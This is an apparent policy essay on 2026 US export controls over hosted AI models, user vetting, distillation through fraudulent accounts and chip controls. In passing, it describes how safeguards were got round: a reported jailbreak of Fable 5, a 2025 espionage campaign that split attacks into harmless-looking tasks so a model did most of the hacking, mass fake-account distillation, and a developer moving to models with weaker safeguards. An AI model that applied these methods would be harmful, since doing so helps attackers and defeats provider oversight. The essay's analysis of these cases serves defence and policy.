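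Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and exposed no unusual capability. Several less capable models matched what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, so Chinese intelligence could have gotten the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain the specific concern.

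The two sides may roughly agree on the timing. Reuters' source close to Anthropic said the administration approached the company on the same Friday as the order, which is consistent with officials having pleaded "for hours". An afternoon is a short time to assess a technical report and fix a model that the company says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic's tests show that the reported results were ordinary, but not how much further a skilled attacker could have taken the method, which officials had to judge that day. The company also had an obvious interest in getting its product back. But the government has published no evidence that the bypass went further, and it let Fable 5 return once Anthropic had blocked the reported technique and made its promises. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that BIS had by then revised its assessment of the risk of diversion. Officials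 seem either to have accepted that the danger was limited or to have cared mostly about future cooperation.

The administration was also in a political quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Lutnick addressed the last letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, rather than to Amodei, which Spencer Fane reads as a way of negotiating around the quarrel. The administration's request to OpenAI two weeks after the order suggests that it was genuinely worried about hacking, though it treated Anthropic more harshly by threatening prosecution.

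### The legal basis

Commerce cited two powers, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

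Neither power obviously covers a hosted model. If a nurse in Toronto asks Fable 5 to translate a leaflet, Anthropic's servers return the translation, but the weights stay where they are. Companies had understood BIS's earlier advice on cloud services to mean that such remote use is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The order nevertheless required a licence for the nurse to use the model. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), it extended the law to "the mere usage" of a model.

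This goes beyond Just Security's argument that a provider becomes an exporter when its model reveals controlled information, such as how to make a missile part, because the nurse receives nothing that is controlled.

Mayer Brown raises two further problems. First, the EAR control "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use another item, but Commerce did not say which item Fable 5 was required for. Second, the military-intelligence provision applies to particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The government could reply that a customer in Toronto may be a front for one in Beijing, and that Anthropic had no quick way to tell. That is a fair practical argument for a broad order, but it relies on a strained reading of a provision that names countries.

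Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, soon asked a court to strike down the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, which left little for an injunction to stop, so a court may never decide whether access to a hosted model is an export.

### What an unpublished letter leaves out

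The public knows about the June letters from Anthropic and from reporters who saw copies. On 18 June, four House members from both parties also relied on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts when they described the order to the Commerce Department, which had issued it. Their twelve questions in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) indicate what information was missing. The members asked whether other models had the same dangerous capability, who would decide to restore access, and whether Commerce had followed the procedure that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies a technology as "emerging".

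The meaning of "foreign" was also uncertain. Anthropic referred to "foreign nationals", while Mayer Brown referred to "foreign persons". Under the EAR, a permanent resident of the United States is not a foreign person, so an Indian engineer with a green card could usually work with controlled technology, even though that engineer is a foreign national in everyday English.

Companies also had to consider indirect use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that an internal tool might automatically pass requests to a restricted model. A foreign contractor in Texas could then trigger a deemed export without knowing which model had processed the request.

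Another article on Mondaq points out that BIS has long used private letters, including one to Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China. Such letters suit a manufacturer that ships goods to known buyers, but they work poorly for a public online service because its customers also need to know the rule.

### After the deletion of 4E091

Until November 2026, the EAR contained a published classification for model weights, 4E091. The Diffusion Rule created it and set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A companion rule extended the control to certain weights made abroad (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The November rule deleted both the classification and the companion rule, according to Holland & Knight.

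Deleting 4E091 does not remove the powers that Commerce used in June. Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not BIS has given it its own classification. 4E091 would not have dealt with the problem either, because it controlled transfers of model weights, and Anthropic's customers never received any. Its training-compute threshold was also a poor guide to hacking ability, since Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5 falls below it.

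The deletion does leave a future order without a published definition of the models it might cover. Under 4E091, a developer could at least count operations to tell whether its model was covered. A company challenging the next order could also point out that BIS dropped its control on weights five months after calling two models an unacceptable risk. BIS could answer that it was only removing a rule based on the wrong measure. Without the companion rule, BIS may also find it harder to claim authority over weights that a company trains in a foreign data centre.

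BIS can write public criteria. Its November rule on remote access sets a numerical threshold and defines the customers it covers. For models, Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category in the EAR, to publish the technical features that concern the government. Developers could then tell whether their next models were likely to be covered. BIS would still have to show that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

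### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The government dealt with OpenAI differently. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 at launch. Axios called it the first time the US government had made such a request to an American AI company before a release.

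OpenAI agreed. The next day it published *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which offered the model to a few trusted partners. OpenAI had told the government who was taking part. The company said that in tests on two browsers, Sol, the strongest version, had found flaws but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI rated the model below its own critical level for hacking.

It is unclear who chose the partners. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report by The Information that the administration would approve customers case by case. If officials could remove names from OpenAI's list, and not just see who had access, they were in effect running a licensing system. OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), though Altman said it was not quite the process the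 company considered optimal.

| | Order of 12 June | Mythos 5 exemption of 26 June | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have access | Anyone except foreign nationals | Listed US organisations, including their foreign staff | Partners whose names the government knew |
| Form | Licence requirement | Exemption from the licence requirement | Government request |
| Penalty for ignoring it | Criminal and civil | As for the order | None stated |
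| Public criteria | None | None | None |

Limiting a model before release is less disruptive than withdrawing it later, because no business depends on it yet. The harm is harder to see, though, because nobody can count the flaws that defenders would have fixed if they had had the model.

### Citizenship as a test of trust

The order excluded people by nationality, so it shut out a French hospital engineer but not an American extortionist. Barring foreigners makes some sense if the main danger is foreign spies, since a government may be able to pressure its citizens abroad. But an intelligence service can also set up a company in Delaware or steal an American's account.

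Citizenship did not determine which individuals regained access to either model. Commerce restored Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, expressly including their foreign staff, and Fable 5 returned for everyone after Anthropic changed the safeguards. An organisation's home country still mattered for Mythos 5, because the list contained only US institutions. Semafor reports that US officials had worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Checking who owns such a company and whom it works with would address that worry much better than checking its employees' citizenship.

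The order affected foreign staff immediately. Anthropic had to repair Fable 5's safeguards while the foreign engineers working on them needed a licence to use the model. Other companies would have had to divide colleagues on the same project by nationality. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, which would make a narrower ban possible in future.

The speed of the withdrawal was an advantage over chip controls, since BIS cannot remove thousands of H100s from foreign data centres on a Friday evening. But the order worked only because the provider was American and obeyed, and it had no effect on Kimi K2.7. Defenders also lost access at once, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

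Anthropic took much longer to restore the models than to switch them off, because it first had to build a filter and reach a settlement. Spencer Fane observes that the 18-day outage was longer than those for which contracts usually give customers a credit, but shorter than those that might let them cancel.

### Reforming the emergency power

The Atlantic Council proposes three changes:

- Commerce should publish the capabilities that trigger a review, how severe a problem must be to justify an order, how much notice companies get and how they can appeal. Congress should then put these criteria into law.
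- CAISI should lead the safety evaluations, and BIS should restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. The think tank warns that CAISI needs more money and that companies may stop sharing information if it can be used against them.
- An emergency order should require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. The relevant committees of Congress should receive it within 48 hours, and the order should expire after 30 days unless officials renew it with new evidence.

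The government has good reason to keep some emergency power. If someone published a method that removes all the safeguards from a leading model, and the provider disputed that it worked, officials could not force the provider to take the model offline under a voluntary framework. The provider would also have a reason to refuse, because it would lose money every day the model was offline. Anthropic objected to the June order but supports a statutory power to block unsafe deployments.

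The Atlantic Council's requirement of ongoing harm seems too strict for such an emergency. It would probably have prevented the June order, since Anthropic knew of no harm from the reported bypass. But it would also make the government wait for the first attacks before responding to a much worse bypass. A better threshold would be credible evidence that a bypass gives attackers substantially more help than they can get elsewhere.

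Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that could help apply it. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on added ability. Companies benefit from low scores for their own models, so CAISI would be a better judge.

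The 30-day limit, by contrast, is too long. The June controls lasted 18 days, so they would have ended before anyone had to justify them again. Congress could let a first order lapse after three days unless officials gave the provider their evidence in writing and persuaded a judge to extend it. It could also require officials to try a narrower remedy first, such as ordering the provider to block one kind of request. Anthropic's new filter did roughly that, and both Americans and foreigners could keep using the rest of the model.

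## Can a provider know who its users are?

Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in June because it had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign. Before trusting somebody with a dangerous capability, a provider may need to know their nationality, who they are, who owns or controls their organisation, whom they are working for, and what they will do with the model's answers. Each question needs its own evidence, and a provider can infer little about one from a good answer to another.

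### Five checks on one applicant

Suppose that Marta, an engineer at a small security-testing firm in Lisbon, applies to use a model that can write working attacks.

Marta's identity is the easiest thing to establish. She photographs her passport and takes a live selfie, and software compares the two. If the passport is genuine and the comparison is right, the provider knows that a real person of that name was in front of the camera that day, but not who will use the account afterwards. The hardware-backed passkey that OpenAI requires of individual members, according to Biometric Update, makes an account harder to steal, but Marta could still lend hers to a colleague. Checks on companies can be less thorough than checks on individuals. heise online's *AI access only with verification* describes an OpenAI process that gives an organisation access to new models once one representative has shown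 an official ID, which identifies only that representative.

Marta's Portuguese passport proves only one citizenship, and she may have another that she does not mention. The EAR rules are based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and the passport does not show whether she has since become a permanent resident of another country. The provider can also check where her payment card comes from and where her connection appears to start, but these are clues to her location. Export rules can depend on both nationality and location. Just Security gives the example of one piece of controlled information that might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, trigger deemed-export rules for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Users can misstate their nationality and location, and some have a strong reason to.

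To find out who owns Marta's firm, the provider can check a company register and ask for the shareholders' names. A register entry establishes that the firm exists and who its directors are on paper, but not whether a shareholder is acting on someone else's instructions. Registers also differ in what they collect. Since March 2025 the US Treasury has exempted American companies from reporting their owners to its register, so a foreign provider may learn less about a firm in Delaware than about one in Lisbon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious link to its parent to resell access to American models.

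Even an honest firm works for clients, whom the provider may also need to check. The provider can ask for a contract and for written permission from the owner of the system that Marta will attack, and it can confirm the permission by calling the owner on a number it found independently. This works well for a hospital but badly for a chain of subcontractors, and it fails completely if the account holder secretly passes on requests from other people. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, its family of models, without telling those customers. They included someone working with data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry and engineers building a case-management system for Chinese police. They had never applied for an Anthropic account, so no check on the account holder could have identified them.

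The provider still has to judge Marta's purpose. She can describe her work, list her certificates and supply references, but these are evidence about her past. One criminal in Anthropic's report claimed to have earned bug bounties (rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, either payment would have looked like excellent proof of professional work.

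A user's name and nationality are the easiest facts to verify, but they reveal the least about whether the user will misuse the model. Monitoring gives better evidence of purpose because it shows what the user is doing. If a security tester has permission to test a hospital in Porto and the model starts scanning a ministry in Warsaw, the provider can stop her. But the provider can't see how she uses an answer after she copies it to another machine, and an authorised attack looks much like a criminal one until someone checks who owns the target.

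### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-documented failure of ordinary account checks is a September 2025 campaign in which, according to Anthropic, Chinese state-sponsored hackers passed off their attacks as defensive testing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the roughly thirty targets.

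The operators divided the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless out of context. Anthropic estimates that people had to step in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign, while the model did most of the rest. The model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the operators could not rely on everything it reported.

After detecting the operation, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent. The group used several accounts, and the company banned them as it found them and warned the affected organisations. The ten days do not include however long the group had been active before detection.

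All this comes from Anthropic's own investigation. The company first wrote that the model had made thousands of requests per second, and a day later corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The mistake did not affect the main finding, but outsiders could not have caught it without the logs. They cannot check the estimate that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work either.

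A stricter check might have delayed the group, but a state intelligence service can obtain genuine passports and pay for a registered company with an office and a website. Ownership and client checks would have had a better chance of stopping the group than a selfie, because a real system owner would have had to confirm authorising the tests.

### Distillation through false accounts

Developers have found far more false accounts run by companies trying to copy their models than by spies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The post attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. A single reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the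 requests used for copying with requests from unrelated customers.

In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and gave figures for five of them. Most of these figures are larger. The rows cover different periods, so they can't be ranked fairly.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
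| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | None given |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

These are allegations by a competitor. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that CNN had asked the three companies named in February for comment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) presents the September figures as Anthropic's claims. Anthropic has long supported export controls, and it used the February findings to argue for them. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that American developers also face accusations of training their models on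 other people's work without permission. Those accusations affect how much sympathy the developers deserve, but they aren't evidence about how many accounts were false.

Other accounts broadly agree. OpenAI told a House committee in February that Chinese companies were getting round its restrictions through third-party routers and unauthorised resellers. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named six companies, five of which were also on Anthropic's list. The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' data, and their advisory is confused on at least one point. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out.

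Checking accounts one at a time failed because a single account often looked normal. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which any business might send. The prompt became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. High volume was another sign. At Alibaba's alleged peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, 3,500 accounts would have averaged about 860 each, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

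Banning the accounts had a limited effect. After Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group of accounts. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, allegedly bought some transcripts from intermediaries that had logged their customers' conversations with Claude, so it did not need its own accounts to get them.

Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only vetted organisations can use. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that vetting keeps everyone out. Copying a model this way takes many answers, and a customer sending millions of requests would stand out among a few hundred organisations. But a spy who wants a working attack on a single server might need to use the model for only an afternoon. The distillation cases show that false accounts are easy to obtain in bulk and that providers can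 eventually detect bulk use. They are much weaker evidence about whether providers would notice someone who used a model sparingly.

### How many honest people a good check would flag

Malicious applicants are probably rare, which limits what even an accurate check can do. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. Suppose also that the provider's check catches 95 per cent of malicious applicants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones.

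- Malicious applicants flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Honest applicants flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999
- Share of flagged applicants who are malicious: 95 ÷ 10,094 ≈ 0.9 per cent

The check flags about 10,100 people, more than 99% of whom are honest, and misses five malicious applicants. If each flagged file takes an hour to review, one person would need about five years of full-time work to review them all. If the provider refuses everyone flagged without review, it turns away almost 10,000 honest people to stop 95 malicious applicants.

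A provider can narrow the pool of users before checking them. It might invite only organisations that run critical systems, or it might give everyone ordinary access and check only accounts that behave suspiciously. The same check gives very different results depending on who is in the pool.

| People checked | Malicious among them | Flagged | Flagged who are malicious | Malicious people the check misses |
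|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 open applicants | 100 | 10,094 | 0.9% | 5 |
| 10,000 invited applicants | 1 | 101 | 0.9% | 0.05 on average |
| 10,000 invited applicants | 10 | 109 | 9% | 0.5 on average |
| 2,000 suspicious accounts | 90 | 105 | 82% | 4.5 on average |

In the second row, a flag is no more reliable than before, but reviewers can examine 101 files properly, and 99 of the 100 malicious people never reach the check. The drawback is that 990,000 people, nearly all of them honest, cannot apply. The third row is less reassuring because privileged access attracts people who want to abuse it, so a smaller pool may contain a larger share of them.

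The last row has the most reliable flags because monitoring has already removed most honest users from the pool. Anthropic does something similar with ordinary accounts when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It can require those users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. But in the example, monitoring missed ten malicious accounts before the identity check began, and the other 90 had already used the model. Monitoring first makes sense when a model's worst answers do limited damage, but the provider should check users before giving them access to a model that can write a working attack on a power grid.

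The assumed 95 per cent detection rate is also generous. The check might catch that share of criminals using stolen cards, but an intelligence service would study it and prepare applicants who could pass. The five applicants in 100 who are missed could be the five most capable.

### What banks have learned

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, and they too must find a few criminals among many honest people. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (2011) estimated in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion worldwide in 2009, and that authorities probably seized or froze around 0.2 per cent of it. The European police agency Europol (2017) found in *From Suspicion to Action* that EU investigators followed up only about a tenth of the suspicious-transaction reports that banks and other businesses filed.

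These numbers depend on more than KYC. A bank can correctly identify a launderer and report the payment, but the police may lack the staff to investigate. The figures also leave out criminals who never tried to open an account because they expected questions. Still, they are a good reason not to judge a vetting scheme by the number of checks or warnings it produces. Regulators punish banks more often for reporting too little than for reporting too much, so banks have an incentive to report anything doubtful. An AI provider that feared prosecution might do the same.

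The best test of ownership checks is an experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2012). The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, across 182 countries. International standards required these firms to identify the real owner, but 48 per cent of the replies contained no request for proper identification, and 22 per cent contained no request for any identity document. Firms in rich countries did worse than firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure to improve.

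So the written rules were a poor guide to what customers met in practice, though enforcement seems to have made a difference. An AI provider that relies on company registers is exposed to the mistakes of everyone who supplied information to them. For example, a shell company that one careless firm set up in 2012 could now produce fourteen years of registration papers.

Banks have two advantages that AI companies lack. A bank can sometimes freeze money after it discovers a fraud, but nobody can take back an answer a model has given. Banks also report suspicions to a national authority that can combine information from many institutions. A distillation campaign spread thinly over five providers might look ordinary to each of them, and the three American agencies recommend something comparable to the banks' system, with model providers, cloud platforms and resellers correlating what they see.

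### Screening employees by nationality

Deemed-export rules are the longest-running example of restricting access to knowledge by citizenship. Employers are much better placed to apply them than a provider is to vet online customers, because employers meet their staff, see their immigration papers and control their computers. Just Security describes how universities and defence companies combine staff screening with access controls, training, logs and audits, and suggests that AI laboratories do the same for foreign employees who use unreleased models.

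Even so, officials have struggled to learn whether the rules work. The General Accounting Office (2002), Congress's audit office, reported in *Export Controls* that the Commerce Department approved 822 deemed-export licences in fiscal year 2001 and rejected three. Almost all the licences came with security conditions, but Commerce staff did not regularly visit companies to check that they complied. The department also screened thousands of visa applications for possible unlicensed exports and picked out 160 cases to investigate, but it could not readily track what happened to those cases.

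An approval rate above 99 per cent might mean that employers applied only for people they had already vetted carefully, or that officials found little in the files to object to. Nobody could tell which without tracking what the licensed employees did afterwards. These figures are 25 years old, and the department may have improved its records since, but an AI provider could easily repeat the mistake by counting approvals without checking what the approved users did.

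In 2007 an advisory committee to the commerce secretary concluded that the deemed-export system no longer served its purpose and should be replaced. It wanted officials to consider a person's ties and activities as well as their current citizenship. This would be fairer to a scientist who left Iran as a child, and stricter with a spy who had recently acquired Canadian citizenship. But officials would need far more personal information and would have to judge loyalty, which is much harder than checking citizenship.

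Nationality checks can also lead companies to break anti-discrimination laws. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export-compliance process discriminated against permanent residents by requiring them to show foreign passports, although they had the same right as citizens to work with the controlled technology. An AI company could make a similar mistake with its customers, and those customers could make it with their employees. Because of the indirect use that Greenberg Traurig warned about in June, a single order could lead thousands of employers to ask their staff about citizenship.

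### What the checks cost honest users

A vetting scheme collects information that thieves and hostile governments want. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to hold customers' IDs and selfies. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the data and can view the records through Persona's system when needed. This keeps the documents off Anthropic's own servers but creates a store of identity documents that links named people to powerful hacking tools. A theft could not be fully remedied, because a security researcher can get a new passport but can't change the face shown in a stolen selfie.

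Monitoring intrudes further because it lets a provider read what users type. Anthropic could describe the Russian official's database and a Chinese user's surveillance of one man only because it had this access. The forwarded conversations also contained hundreds of other people's names, email addresses and company data. The public interest in exposing such cases is strong, but the same access would let a provider read a hospital's list of unpatched flaws or a lawyer's notes on a client. Providers should restrict who can see the content, record each time someone views it, and delete what they do not need. Anthropic's 30-day retention period for Fable 5 is a reasonable compromise for most customers, though an investigator who learns of an intrusion two months later would find the content deleted.

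Document rules also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official identification. Few of them want a model that writes cyberattacks, but document checks will also exclude some people with the right skills. Anthropic does not accept temporary paper IDs, student cards or digital driving licences, so a refugee with only provisional papers would fail its check. A volunteer who maintains important open-source software may have a passport but no employer, registered company or professional certificate. Providers could accept other evidence, such as years of public contributions and a recommendation from another maintainer. Checking this evidence is harder to automate, but providers may learn more about the applicant from it than from a company registration.

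Strict rules can also lead providers to avoid whole groups of customers. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, about half of the banking authorities that responded reported a decline in correspondent banking, in which banks hold accounts for banks in other countries. Compliance costs were one reason, because it was cheaper for a large bank to drop a small foreign one than to investigate its customers. An AI company could make the same calculation about Bolivia or Chad, where it might have few security customers and know little about local registers. RUSI expects restrictions on closed models to make countries in the Global South more reluctant to depend on them, and cites national and regional projects in Latin America, Africa and Asia as alternatives.

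Delay is easier to estimate. In the open pool of a million applicants, ten reviewers would need about six months to get through the flagged files, so some honest applicants would wait that long. If open models catch up in four months, the defenders among them would get access too late to have a head start. A provider could grant limited access in the meantime, such as scans of the applicant's own code, and it should review hospitals and software maintainers before people who want to experiment.

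The agencies advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the stolen answers less useful. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing it. If that customer were using the model to check medical software or a power station's defences, an open refusal would be much safer.

### Raising the cost and leaving a trail

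Supporters of vetting can accept most of this and still argue that it is worthwhile, because it keeps out most people who would misuse a model and forces skilled attackers to spend time and leave evidence. OpenAI tells applicants that it does not expect its additional checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work in combination with other safeguards. Anthropic took the same approach to jailbreaks of Fable 5, trying to make the broadest ones very difficult to develop and to detect the rest quickly.

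Some evidence supports both halves of this argument. MiniMax would not have needed a disguised company if it could have bought access openly. Anthropic also traced the February campaigns, linking DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matching records of Moonshot's activity to the public profiles of its senior staff, and identifying MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training.

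Anthropic worked out who was behind the accounts despite their false identities, mostly without relying on identity documents. It used technical records of the requests, shared payment methods, the timing of traffic and information from other companies. This is good evidence that monitoring can work, but it leaves open how much an identity check would have added beyond another forged or stolen document to investigate.

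Making access harder at one provider may also just send attackers to another. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities after the model's safeguards spoiled the results, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because its staff thought the safeguards there were weaker. The obstacle was a refusal rather than an identity check, but a company that faced a strict identity check could respond the same way. A trail also helps prosecutors only if it leads to someone they can reach. An extortionist in Rotterdam may go to prison, but a Chinese state employee almost certainly won't. Even then, the victims can fix the vulnerability and the provider can warn others.

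Whether vetting is worth its costs is a question that better data could go a long way towards answering. Five kinds would help most.

1. **Invented applicants.** Independent researchers could repeat the shell-company experiment on AI providers, with the consent of senior managers but without warning the reviewers. If none of 100 realistic false applicants gets through, the true failure rate for applicants like these is probably below 3 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300.
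2. **Misuse with and without the check.** A provider could introduce an identity check for randomly chosen groups of customers at different times, while giving all of them the same access. A simple comparison of verified and unverified users would mislead, because people who volunteer their passports are probably more honest to begin with.
3. **Time to detection.** Providers could publish how long each abusive account was active before they noticed it, and how much it had done. A trail that takes six months to follow does little for the victims.
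4. **Refusals and waiting times.** These should be broken down by country and type of applicant, with the results of appeals. If half of the rejected volunteers win on appeal, the original check is too crude.
5. **The price of an approved account.** If criminals pay $50 for one, the check is a nuisance. If they pay $50,000, it keeps out most of them.

Providers already hold the data for the third and fourth, and could publish them without revealing their detection methods. The first needs only a willing company and patient researchers. It would be sensible to run it before a scheme grows from hundreds of organisations to hundreds of thousands, while the provider can still re-examine everyone it has approved.

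## How the two kinds of control compare

Chip controls limit a rival's ability to train strong models and run many copies of them, while vetting limits what people can do with a finished model that stays on its provider's servers. A complete ban on chip exports would not stop an extortionist in Rotterdam from opening an account with an American provider, and a perfect identity check would not stop a Chinese company from training its own flaw-finding model.

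The two controls date from different stages of the technology. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent* cites Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry and thinks "the real cause" of the 2022 chip controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Vetting customers became urgent four years later, when finished models were good enough at hacking that a single customer could do serious damage with one.

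### When one can replace the other

Chip controls cannot replace vetting against criminals and spies who use hosted models, because using a model briefly doesn't require a data centre. A government that wants its own models doesn't need to apply for an account, so vetting is no substitute for chip controls in that case.

The two controls overlap more when a foreign company wants to use AI on a large scale. A bank in Shanghai that wants a model to answer millions of customers' questions can run an open-weight model on chips it buys or rents, or pay an American provider for each answer. If Washington blocks only the chips, the bank can still pay the provider, while blocking only its account with the provider gives it more reason to look for chips. A government that wanted to deny China the economic benefits of AI would therefore need both controls.

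A government that worried only about dangerous uses could let the bank buy access to an AI model but not the chips. The provider could watch for hacking and close the account, and the bank would have no hardware to pass on to the army. This is the most plausible case for using trusted access in place of a chip ban, and it is even stronger for a bank in Jakarta or Warsaw. But the bank would have to let a foreign company process its customers' questions, and trust the US government not to cut it off.

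Chatham House expects people to get round any single point of control. It proposes layered controls instead, including thresholds on training compute and formal limits on access to running models.

### Which control touches which route

There are at least seven ways to get a dangerous capability. In the table, "chip limits" are export bans based on a chip's speed and destination, and "buyer checks" cover data centres and their tenants.

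| Route | Chip limits | Buyer checks | User vetting | Developer rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Smuggling chips | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Renting compute abroad | Barely | Above a threshold | No | No |
| Using a hosted model under a false identity | No | Rarely | Partly | Can require monitoring |
| Distilling a hosted model | Limit the model that learns | Same | Partly | Can require detection |
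| Stealing weights | Limit copies | Limit copies | No | Yes |
| Downloading open weights | Limit copies | Limit copies | No | Only before release |

Chip limits only partly prevent smuggling because an exporter's licence does not show where a chip goes next. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls rest on the assumption that officials can check how buyers use chips, detect shipments through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls do not give officials these abilities.

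Renting was the largest gap until November 2026. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers as BIS tightened its rules on China, according to National Law Review. In early 2025, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, about 18 per cent of the country's projected total. The threshold in the November rule corresponds to about one megawatt of H100 servers, so a tenant of that size would exceed it hundreds of times over even if AI chips filled only part of the space.

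Buyer checks can, in rare cases, affect someone who uses a hosted model under a false name. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the November rule also covers computing power used to supply models to restricted companies.

Distillation is the hardest entry to judge. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* repeats Anthropic's argument that copying a model on a large scale takes substantial compute, so export controls directly limit it. A rough calculation suggests otherwise for the copying itself. Training takes about six operations for each token and each parameter in use. Suppose that Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges with Claude averaged 1,000 tokens, and that the model learning from them used 50 billion parameters at a time:

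6 × 50 billion × 151 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10²² operations

A Chinese company can rent 757 H100s at one site without crossing the threshold, and these could do this in less than two days, or in about 17 days if the exchanges were ten times as long. Chip controls have much more effect on the steps before and after. The developer first needs a model capable of learning from the answers, which takes perhaps a hundred times as much compute, and later needs chips to serve customers.

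Someone who steals weights or downloads them from a public site still needs chips to run them, so chip controls limit how many copies they can run even after every other control has failed.

### Precision, speed and mistakes

Chip controls are imprecise because a chip has many uses. Refusing H100s to a Chinese buyer might slow down a weapons laboratory or a company that reads X-rays. Vetting can distinguish between two people in the same office, although it will misjudge some applicants. In a large open pool, most of the applicants it flagged would be honest. Vetting can also be as crude as a chip ban, as it was when the June order sorted people by nationality.

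A government can restrict a hosted model within hours, as one did in June. New chip rules can stop shipments almost as quickly but take much longer to affect chips already in use. However, a chip ban has a longer effect, since a company that cannot get chips this year will have less computing power for several years.

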